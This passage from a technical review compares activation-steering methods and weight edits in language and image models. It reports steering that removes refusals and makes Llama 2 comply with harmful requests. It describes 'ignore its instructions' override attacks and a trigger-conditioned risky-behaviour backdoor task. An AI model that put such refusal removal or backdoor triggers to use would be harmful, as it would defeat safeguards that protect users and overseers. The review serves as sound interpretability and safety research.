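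Vectors trained with RePS outscore those trained with language modelling by a clear margin on the Gemma 2 models, but only slightly on the Gemma 3 models. Vectors trained with BiPO, an older preference objective, scored only about 0.2 on the Gemma 2 models. The choice of layer matters as much as the objective. Moving the RePS vector from layer 20 to layer 31 of the 9B model lowered its score from 0.892 to 0.624.

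On the 27B model, the simplest trained edit, an added vector, did best, and LoReFT almost failed. LoReFT can add any constant vector at a token it edits, so lack of expressiveness at a single token can't be the reason. A possible reason is that LoReFT edited only prompt tokens, while the Gemma 3 models could write up to 768 tokens instead of 128. But LoRA has no such restriction and also did worse than the vector, which suggests a training problem as well. Wu, Yu and colleagues say that a more thorough search for settings might improve both methods. Bao and colleagues' later results, with vectors at just four prompt tokens, also suggest that a method can score well by editing only the prompt.

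Vectors clearly outperformed prompting only when users tried to override the steering. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 20 rules, such as a ban on certain formats, and subtracted the trained vector to suppress each behaviour. The attacking prompts told the model to ignore its instructions. On the 27B model, a written instruction scored at most 0.275 against these attacks, while the vector scored 0.734. Larger models were easier to attack when the defence was a written instruction, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. Without an attack, written instructions still suppressed ordinary AxBench concepts better than vectors did on all four models.

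### Letting the strength depend on the context

All the vector methods on AxBench choose one strength per concept and apply it to every token. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the fixed direction but compute the strength from the hidden state:

h → h + (c·h + c₀)v

Here v is a steering vector of length 1, and training adjusts the vector c, called the sensing vector, and the number c₀. In the earlier notation, this is a rank-1 DiReFT edit with W₂ fixed at v. With c = 0, the edit becomes an ordinary constant vector. The method, CLAS, uses a separate v, c and c₀ in every layer and edits every token.

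In one demonstration, Llama 3.1 8B had to write a positive sentence in one field of a structured record, write a negative sentence in another, and copy a given text unchanged into a third. A constant vector pushes all three fields in the same direction. CLAS completed the task with a single steering vector in each layer because it could change the sign of the steering strength from field to field.

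The main tests cover 11 tasks, including translation, step-by-step arithmetic, C++ programming and removing refusals. The prompts never name the desired behaviour. To find v, Hsu and colleagues trained a classifier on up to 200 labelled prompts per task, then trained c and c₀ on only ten example responses. For the fixed-vector baseline, they used the same vectors with one strength for all layers, and chose that strength by generating and scoring responses. For LoRA and ReFT, they trained rank-1 updates using the ten responses alone. They used the DiReFT version of ReFT and applied it at every token rather than only at prompt tokens. The table gives average accuracy over ten tasks.

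| Model | Fixed vector | CLAS | ReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 58.3 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 | 86.3 | 76.8 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.6 | 83.5 | 73.7 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.1 | 88.4 | 84.9 | 77.9 |

The eleventh task, removing refusals, is missing because only the fixed vectors and CLAS succeeded at it. With 50 test prompts per task, these averages have a standard error of up to about 2 points. The lead over LoRA on the 8B model is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, but the lead over fixed vectors is not.

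The advantage of CLAS over fixed vectors depended on the task. Averaged over the four models, CLAS scored 34 points higher in step-by-step arithmetic and 22 points higher in translation into Chinese and French. The gain was 1.5 points for positive sentiment, and CLAS did 5 points worse for an overly ornate writing style. A calculation or a translation needs different changes at different points, whereas a style can apply equally to every token.

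But CLAS and the fixed-vector baseline differ in more than their formulas. CLAS learns a separate strength for each layer by gradient descent, while the baseline uses a single strength for the whole model. Comparing CLAS with a constant strength trained separately for each layer would isolate the benefit of using the hidden state. Another reason for caution is that DSAS, an older method, did no better than fixed vectors on most models. It varies the strength with a classifier's output but multiplies all layers by one common number. Hsu and colleagues conclude that adaptive strength isn't enough by itself and has to be learned by training on the desired responses.

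CLAS's lead over ReFT can't be due to expressiveness, because rank-1 DiReFT can produce every edit that CLAS can. CLAS had more information, from the labelled prompts, and fewer parameters to fit with ten responses. On the smallest model, learning its own direction apparently helped DiReFT more than a good starting direction helped CLAS. Higher ranks didn't consistently improve either ReFT or LoRA.

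To test how much the variable strength contributes, Hsu and colleagues replaced the steering vector in each layer with a random direction. The three larger models averaged between 25% and 36% over all 11 tasks with a fixed strength, and 63% to 72% with trained strengths. Steering a single coordinate of the hidden state in each layer still gave 64% to 67%. In Llama 3.1 8B, CLAS trains about 131,000 parameters across 32 layers, so it is a large set of trained edits even when the directions are arbitrary.

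The steering vectors from the classifiers still performed better and remained useful for detection. A simple classifier given only a hidden state's component along such a vector recognised the concept with 93% to 97% accuracy, averaged over layers. The directions LoRA and ReFT learned gave 68% to 74%, little better than the 66% to 68% from random directions.

### What stronger steering costs

Steering towards one task can damage performance on others. Hsu and colleagues steered models to do arithmetic, to refuse harmful requests or to stop refusing, and then ran all 11 tests. General instruction following barely declined, but performance on narrow tasks sometimes dropped sharply, so a broad benchmark alone would have missed most of the damage. LoRA and ReFT caused the largest drops. Some drops are desirable, as when a model trained to refuse unsafe requests declines to summarise an explicit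 text.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, studied how this damage grows with strength. They describe steering vectors, LoRA and updates to a single weight matrix as changes to one linear layer. If the layer normally computes Wx + b, the changed layer computes

(W + mΔW)x + b + mΔb

where m is the strength. A steering vector supplies only Δb, LoRA supplies a low-rank ΔW, and a local weight update supplies both.

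The team separates two effects that a combined score mixes together. Preference is the model's inclination towards the target concept, and utility is its ability to give a sensible answer of any kind. For each prompt they prepare two answers, such as a positive and a negative restaurant review, and compute the probability of each. If P₊ and P₋ are these probabilities, then

- preference = log(P₊ / P₋)
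- utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

For example, if the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1 before steering, preference is 1.10 and utility is −0.41. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.18 and 0.02, preference doubles to 2.20, but utility falls to −1.39 because the total probability of the two answers drops from 0.4 to 0.2.

Utility counts only two specific answers, so it falls if steering makes the model prefer a different but equally good review. For answers longer than a few words, both probabilities are tiny, and utility is almost the same as the log-probability of the likelier answer. Utility measures how far the model has moved away from the prepared texts, which may or may not be a loss of quality.

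Xu and colleagues varied the strength m of all three kinds of change in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, testing psychopathic traits, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. The curves had much the same shape in every case. Preference rose almost linearly at small strengths, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0, declined as m moved away from zero in either direction, and eventually levelled off.

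Their explanation is that the hidden states of ordinary text lie near a curved, low-dimensional surface, and that later layers handle states far from it badly. They describe this with a decay factor D(m), which for positive strengths is

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

where m₊ is the strength at which the edited state is closest to the surface, and L and p set how quickly quality falls beyond it. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The model for preference is (αm + β)D(m) plus a constant, and for utility βD(m) plus a constant, with each curve's constants fitted separately.

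As an illustration, take m₊ = 0, L = 25, p = ½, α = 1 and β = 0 for preference.

| Strength m | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay factor D(m) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Preference, mD(m) | 0.98 | 3.54 | 4.47 | 4.85 | 4.96 |

Raising the steering strength from 10 to 20 adds less than a tenth to preference but almost halves the decay factor, and with it the variable part of utility. Past a certain point, stronger steering greatly reduces utility while barely improving preference.

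The formulas fit the measured curves closely, with an average R² of at least 0.94 for every method, where 1 is a perfect fit. But the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and would fit almost any smooth curve of this shape well, so the good fit is weak evidence for the curved surface. Simpler properties of a transformer could produce a similar shape, since small edits have roughly linear effects and normalisation limits the effect of very large ones.

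The shared curves also don't show that the three methods are equally expressive. Each curve tracks the effect of scaling one trained change, while expressiveness is the range of changes a method can make across different inputs. Two methods can have identical strength curves even if only one of them can raise a behaviour for some prompts and lower it for others.

### Training for preference and utility together

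SPLIT, the training objective that Xu and colleagues derived from this analysis, uses both prepared answers. Let L₊ be the negative log-probability of the answer with the concept and L₋ that of the answer without it. The loss is

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ · max(θ − (L₋ − L₊), 0)

The first two terms keep both answers probable, which protects utility as the team defines it. The last term pushes preference, L₋ − L₊, up to a target θ and then becomes zero. If λ₊, λ₋ and γ are all 1, the terms in L₋ cancel until preference reaches the target, so at first training raises the probability of only the desired answer. After that it makes both answers more probable, unless preference drops below the target again.

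The table shows combined scores on the ten AxBench concepts, on the usual scale from 0 to 2.

| Model and form | Language modelling | RePS | SPLIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, local weights | 1.454 | 1.636 | 1.623 |
| Gemma 2 9B, LoRA | 1.519 | 1.653 | 1.641 |
| Gemma 2 9B, vector | 1.449 | 1.555 | 1.648 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, local weights | 1.129 | 1.416 | 1.433 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 1.318 | 1.401 | 1.636 |
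| Qwen2.5 7B, vector | 1.580 | 1.641 | 1.650 |

RePS did slightly better than SPLIT in two of the six rows, although Xu and colleagues describe SPLIT as consistently better. SPLIT had the highest score for the concept alone in all six. With SPLIT, constant vectors did at least as well as the two kinds of weight update on both models, so input-dependent changes showed no advantage on these ten concepts.

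These concepts are much easier than the full benchmark. The unsteered Gemma model scores 0.495 on them. The difference of means scores 1.055 on them, compared with 0.322 on all 500 concepts at the same layer. So SPLIT's score of 1.65 on these concepts doesn't show that it outperforms prompting, which scored about 1.07 on the full set.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Steering is much more reliable for some concepts than for others, which an average over many concepts doesn't show. Even when a vector strengthens a behaviour on average, it can have no effect on some prompts and the opposite effect on others. To look for the cause, Braun tested contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality.

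He found two properties of the hidden states that predict reliable steering. The first is how closely the individual training differences align with their average, which becomes the steering vector. Suppose two question pairs give the differences (5, 1) and (5, −1). Their average is (5, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with it. If the differences are instead (5, 1) and (−4, 1), the average is (0.5, 1) and the similarities are 0.61 and −0.22, so the steering vector points away from the second pair's difference.

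The second property is how clearly the hidden states for the two answers separate along the steering vector. Subtracting the two groups' averages yields a vector even when the groups overlap heavily. But the shift it describes is then small relative to the spread within each group, so a state's position along the vector indicates little about the behaviour. Researchers can measure both properties from the training examples alone and spot an unreliable vector before generating any text.

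Braun concludes that steering vectors fail when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour, which would make the failures a limit of constant edits. But his evidence concerns extracted vectors, which can fail for other reasons. In Cao and colleagues' test, contrastive activation addition never got Llama 2 7B Chat to comply with harmful requests, whereas a trained constant vector often did. Hidden-state differences can also disagree across prompts when the edits that would work do not, because whether one vector works on every prompt depends on the gradients, which can't always be inferred from the training differences. Training constant vectors by gradient descent on the 36 question sets, and comparing them with rank-1 input-dependent edits at the same tokens, would help to show which failures come from adding the same vector to every input.

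## Trained models whose weight changes act like steering

Benchmarks test what simple edits can do by training each method separately and comparing the scores. Researchers can also take a finetuned model and look for a hidden-state edit that reproduces the change from finetuning. If adding a constant vector reproduces most of that change, finetuning probably used little of its extra expressiveness on the task.

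### A LoRA update that adds one vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied out-of-context reasoning, in which a finetuned model uses what it learned from its training examples to answer questions of a different kind. This generalisation looks too sophisticated for a constant vector to produce. In one task, a model trained on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and real cities can afterwards name the hidden city and answer questions about it. In a second, the model learns the outputs of a function with a meaningless name and then describes the function in words or code. In a third, it learns to always pick the riskier of two options, or always the safer one, and then reports that it is risk-seeking or cautious.

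The team finetuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 LoRA on the MLPs. Updating only the last MLP matrix of one well-chosen layer generalised at least as well as updating all layers, and often better. On the city and function tasks, all-layer LoRA barely generalised, probably because it overfitted. The best layer was 22 for the risk task, 15 for a task in which the hidden city was Tokyo, and 2 for the function 3x + 2.

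To find out what the single-layer update does, Wang, Engels and colleagues subtracted the MLP's original output from its output with LoRA at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Across the 780 pairs of these 40 difference vectors, the absolute cosine similarity was almost always close to 1, so the update used essentially one direction out of a possible 64.

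This result establishes a fixed direction, but not a fixed strength. The vectors 3u, u and −2u also have cosine similarities of 1 or −1 with each other. The team therefore tested whether a constant vector could replace the update, and extracted one in two ways:

- take the first principal component of 20 difference vectors
- scale the 20 difference vectors from the training example to length 1 and average them

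In both cases they set the vector's length to the average component of LoRA's additions along that direction.

For the function 3x + 2, the extracted vectors matched LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well overall. In late layers even LoRA had low accuracy. The extracted vectors omit both the variation in LoRA's strength and the small variation in its direction, and the experiment doesn't show which of the two was useful.

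Vectors trained directly by gradient descent matched or outperformed LoRA on all three tasks. In the city and function tasks, though, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the codename. In the notation of triples, Φ is constant but P depends on the text, so the researchers supplied a condition that LoRA had to learn. Gemma 3 also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so how much of the vector reaches the stream depends on the rest of that output.

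Wang, Engels and colleagues hypothesise that the base model already represents the concept, and that LoRA and vector training both steer hidden states towards this representation. The results from the risk task fit this hypothesis well. When they converted the extracted vector for safe behaviour directly into token scores, the top tokens included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. The extracted vectors for the other tasks didn't produce readable tokens.

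The function task fits less well. An obvious steering vector to try is the difference between the model's hidden states for the real function's name and for the codename. This difference worked in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Vectors trained with different random seeds also differed considerably from each other. If training does find an existing representation, many different vectors can lead to it.

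### How a constant vector can act conditionally

In a fourth task, the model has to choose risky options when the prompt contains a trigger and safe options otherwise. Adding a single vector to the final token of every prompt achieved nearly 100% accuracy on new prompts of the same kind, even though a constant edit seems unable to produce behavior that depends on the prompt.

The likely explanation is attention. Adding v to the final token changes its query, which is compared with the keys of earlier tokens. If the new query matches the trigger's key, the final token attends much more to the trigger. For example, if the trigger originally gets 10% of the attention and v raises its pre-softmax score by 3, its share becomes 69%. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches the new query. When Wang, Engels and colleagues restored the final token's original queries in every layer, the trigger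 stopped working.

Neither the vector nor LoRA passed the out-of-context part of this task, which was to report that the model had a backdoor, so it remains unclear from this case whether such reports need more than a vector. The case shows, however, that a constant edit can produce different behaviour on different inputs if the frozen layers can distinguish those inputs.

### Fixed vectors in image and video generators

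The most thorough comparison of this kind concerns diffusion transformers, which generate images or videos. They start from random noise, and at each step the transformer predicts a velocity, the direction in which to change the noisy picture. Developers often finetune them with reinforcement learning to raise the pictures' scores on some reward, such as legible text or predicted human preference. The text to draw depends on the prompt, so one might expect this training to need input-dependent changes.

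Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, studied eight public models post-trained with reinforcement learning. For each, they froze the original model and added a constant vector to every block output. The vector is the same for every prompt and for all tokens of the same type, but text and image tokens have separate vectors. There are also separate vectors for early and late steps, and for the runs with and without the prompt, which most of these models combine at each step. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the vectors have 288,768 parameters in total, 1.5% as many as the LoRA update used for reinforcement learning.

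The team trained the vectors to reproduce the finetuned model's velocities, without using the reward. They also tried extraction, which adds the average difference between the two models' block outputs. Finally, they trained a LoRA update on the same data, with the same number of parameters as the vectors. The table shows the percentage of the reward gain that each method recovered for five of the eight models.

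| Model | Reward | Average difference | Trained vectors | LoRA of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | predicted preference | 61.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | legible text | 21.5 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | requested objects | 12.2 | 95.9 | 93.4 |
| Wan2.1 (video) | predicted preference | 59.3 | 111.9 | 69.7 |
| Wan2.2 (video) | score on visual puzzles | 60.8 | 89.8 | 82.1 |

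Across all six image models, the trained vectors recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the gain. They did clearly better than LoRA on Wan2.1, and the other six comparisons showed no detectable difference. These comparisons don't test the formula alone, because the location of the edit also differed. LoRA changed only the attention output matrices, while the vectors acted on whole blocks. A rank-1 input-dependent edit at the block outputs would have kept the location the same.

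The low scores in the third column match a pattern in language models, where extracted vectors often do much worse than trained ones. For legible text, the average difference even points in the wrong direction, and the part of the trained vectors perpendicular to it produced 96% of their gain.

The vectors also reproduced the training's side effects. On Stable Diffusion, training for predicted preference had cut a measure of colour variation to 55.0% of its original value and the diversity of images for a single prompt to 51.7%. The vectors cut them to 54.2% and 52.2%.

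The vectors reproduced the reward gain more fully than the whole change from finetuning. For legible text, they recovered 94.4% of the reward gain but closed only 68.9% of the squared gap between the two models' velocities. The original LoRA updates also relied on more than one direction. When Meral and colleagues reduced them to rank 1, the updates kept only 43% of the preference gain and 63% of the text gain. In the out-of-context study, by contrast, the LoRA update itself worked along one direction.

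To check whether constant vectors can approximate any small change, the team also replaced the trained updates with random ones of similar effect size. Trained vectors reduced the velocity error by 33% to 44% for the random updates, compared with 69% to 87% for the trained updates. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to produce changes that are unusually close to constant shifts.

How does one vector help a model write different words for different prompts? In Stable Diffusion, image tokens attend to both image and text tokens. Leaving normalisation aside, a constant shift of the text tokens moves every text key by the same vector δ. If an image token with query q gives a share m of its attention to the text, the new share m′ satisfies

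m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) × exp(q·δ/√dₖ)

where dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Suppose m is 0.2 at two places in the picture, but the exponent is 1 at the first and −1 at the second. The share rises to 0.40 at the first and falls to 0.08 at the second, so the same shift makes one place read the prompt more and the other read it less.

The vectors lost most of their gains when image tokens used the unsteered model's text keys and values, which supports this account. They kept only 20.5% of their gain in legible text and 10.5% of their preference gain. In the same test, the models finetuned by reinforcement learning kept 26.4% and 24.5%, respectively.

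### Teaching an image model someone new

The vectors did worse at reproducing a model that had learned a new subject from examples. DreamBooth is a supervised method that uses a few pictures to teach an image model to associate a person or object with a trigger word. Meral and colleagues invented six people, generated ten pictures of each and trained a DreamBooth LoRA on FLUX.1-dev for each one. They then fitted constant vectors and a LoRA of equal size to each finetuned model, and used face recognition to measure how closely new images resembled the person. The table shows what percentage of the full gain in resemblance the vectors recovered, what further percentage the LoRA recovered and what percentage was still missing.

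| Person | Recovered by constant vectors | Added by LoRA | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 71 | 14 | 15 |
| 3 | 73 | 8 | 19 |
| 4 | 79 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 83 | 8 | 9 |
| 6 | 71 | 14 | 15 |

The vectors recovered between 68% and 83% of the gain, and LoRA did better for all six people. For four public DreamBooth models, the vectors recovered 73% to 95% of the gain in resemblance, and LoRA recovered 94% to 100%. The vectors reproduced the general appearance but missed details such as the painted face of a toy cat.

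However, input-dependence accounts for only part of the shortfall. For person 1, the vectors fell 32 points short of the full gain, and LoRA recovered 14 of those points. LoRA closed less than half of the gap for each of the six people. The small number of parameters could explain the rest.

### Reinforcement learning with nothing but vectors

Fitting vectors to a finetuned model shows that suitable vectors exist, but not that reinforcement learning can find them on its own. Meral and colleagues tested this by running reinforcement learning on Stable Diffusion with only the vectors trainable, starting from zero. These vectors achieved 103.6% of finetuning's gain in predicted preference and 104.6% of its gain in legible text. Since the same formula can match finetuning, the fitted vectors' shortfall of a few per cent must come from the fitting. In a study, 25 raters preferred images made with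 the trained vectors to the unedited model's images about 60 to 65% of the time, and had no clear preference between them and the fully finetuned models' images.

Earlier work found similar results in language models. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which acts as a bias on the layer's output. On mathematical reasoning, these vectors matched the accuracy of models with all weights trained. They add roughly 130,000 parameters to a model with 8 billion, or about 0.0016%. The paper's workshop version covers four base models on GSM8K and MATH, and the vectors beat full training in several cases. It presents this as support for the view that the base model already has the reasoning skills.

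*Label-Free Steering* (Vakada, Li and Ji, 2026), as Meral and colleagues summarise it, trains steering vectors in the same way but with a reward that needs no correct answers. It builds on test-time reinforcement learning, which usually rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. A majority vote contains no outside information about which answers are right, so it's hard to see how such training could teach a model new mathematics, though it can make the model give its most common answer more consistently.

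The small number of trained parameters is weaker evidence than it seems that training relies on skills the model already had. A single trained vector can make a model write over a hundred random tokens, so the 130,000 numbers in Sinii and colleagues' vectors could hold plenty of new content. The reward is better evidence, because a right-or-wrong score provides at most one bit per sampled answer, and the model can be rewarded only for solutions it already produces at least occasionally.

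Some reasoning behaviours may still need a decision about when to use them. Meral and colleagues describe a study by Venhoff and colleagues (2026), *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, in which a classifier decides where in the text to add each of several steering vectors. This method closed most of the gap between base models and models trained to reason, but its choice of vector depends on the input.

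### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model

A weight edit made without training raised the same question in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without gradients. The small model tends to repeat itself in its reasoning until it reaches its token limit. Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the 32,768-token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Takehi and colleagues presented the result as evidence that language models can directly read and write neural network weights.

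In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) reconstructed the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each. It subtracted the average hidden state over the productive texts from the average over the looping texts, then scaled the difference to length 1. The result is a difference-of-means steering vector, u, which points in the direction hidden states move when the model loops.

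Astra then edited the last MLP matrix, W_d, in two layers. The MLP's output is a weighted sum of this matrix's columns, with the features m as the weights:

W_d m = m₁w₁ + m₂w₂ + …

For selected columns, Astra subtracted a multiple α of the part that lies along u:

wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

Every changed column moves by some multiple of u. If vⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for the selected columns and 0 for the others, the new output is

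W_d m + (v·m)u

So the edit adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by v·m, which is linear in the MLP's features. The rank-1 weight update is equivalent to adding a steering vector whose strength depends on the input.

When every column is edited, v·m is −α times the component of the MLP's output along u, so the edit is the projection that Zou and colleagues used in 2023, applied to that output. Astra tried this version, and then a more selective one that edited only the 64 columns per layer that contributed most to looping. The table shows accuracy on practice problems, with a new batch for each edit.

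| Edit in layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

Editing selected columns can change an output that projection would leave unchanged. Suppose u = (1, 0), the columns are w₁ = (2, 1) and w₂ = (−1, 3), and m = (1, 2). The output is (0, 7), which has no component along u, so projection has no effect on it. Applying the column edit to w₁ alone, with α = 6, turns w₁ into (−10, 1) and the output into (−12, 7). The strength of the effect depends on which features produced the output, which can't be determined from the output alone.

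Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about eight hours. Barry replaced the second step with a linear program that finds the smallest v for which v·m is strongly negative on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones. The resulting edit changed only eight columns per layer and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests.

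In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) argue that Astra was in effect doing activation steering with well-chosen synthetic data. They kept the direction u and trained a sensing vector to set the strength, as in CLAS. This improved on Astra's edit, so Astra's rule for the strength was good but not the best available for that direction.

They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts were substantially more effective than Qwen's own outputs for building u. The advantage was modest in Barry's tests, where a direction built from Qwen's own outputs scored about four points lower on both mathematics sets and slightly higher on instruction following. Barry's steering strengths came from the linear program, which may have compensated for a worse direction.

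It is less clear how much of this depends on a variable strength. Barry also reports that a steering vector has the same effect, which would mean that steering at a constant strength is enough to stop most of the loops.

The edit almost certainly didn't teach Qwen any mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44% to 52% with its long reasoning mode off, the default setting. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to only 7.7% at most.

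### Does new content need input-dependent edits?

These results suggest that constant edits can bring out abilities a model already has, while new content requires input-dependent edits. Meral and colleagues hypothesise something close to the first claim, that reinforcement learning mainly steers an image model towards what it can already compute.

Testing the first half requires evidence of the ability that doesn't come from the edit itself. Otherwise the argument is circular, because any success with a constant vector would count as proof that the ability was there. Meral and colleagues have some such evidence. They picked prompts on which the original image model had failed to draw the requested objects in all three attempts. On a fourth attempt it succeeded 14.9% of the time, so the ability was present but unreliable. The vectors recovered 97.7% of the finetuned model's improvement on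 these prompts. For legible text, vectors fitted on only 64 prompts kept at least 94% of the gain, which would be surprising if they had to store how to draw each word.

The second half of the rule is much weaker. Constant vectors recovered at least two thirds of the resemblance to people who don't exist, and in language models a single vector can store random text. A constant edit can evidently hold some new content, though it missed fine detail in the DreamBooth tests.

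The contrast between the two sets of image experiments also has two possible causes, the new subjects and the training method. The models with new subjects learned from example pictures, while the others learned from a reward. Supervised training may produce changes that are harder to reproduce with vectors even when the content is familiar. Fitting vectors to a model that had learned legible text from example pictures would separate the two explanations.

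A constant edit isn't always enough, even when the model already has the ability. CLAS, which varies the steering strength, clearly beat fixed vectors on step-by-step arithmetic and translation, which the models could already do to some degree. Constant edits also did worse than LoReFT in the 2024 ablation on arithmetic. Part of each gap may come from how the researchers trained or tuned the constant vectors. Sinii and colleagues showed that constant vectors can do very well on mathematics when reinforcement learning trains one for every layer.

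Weight changes may also generalise to new situations better than activation steering. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a method that finetunes one copy of a model towards a behaviour and another towards its opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other. Adding or removing this difference often controlled behaviour in unfamiliar situations better than activation steering did, before general abilities began to decline. The behaviours included sycophancy, which chat models show without special training, so a weight change can have an advantage even when the model doesn't need to learn a new behaviour.
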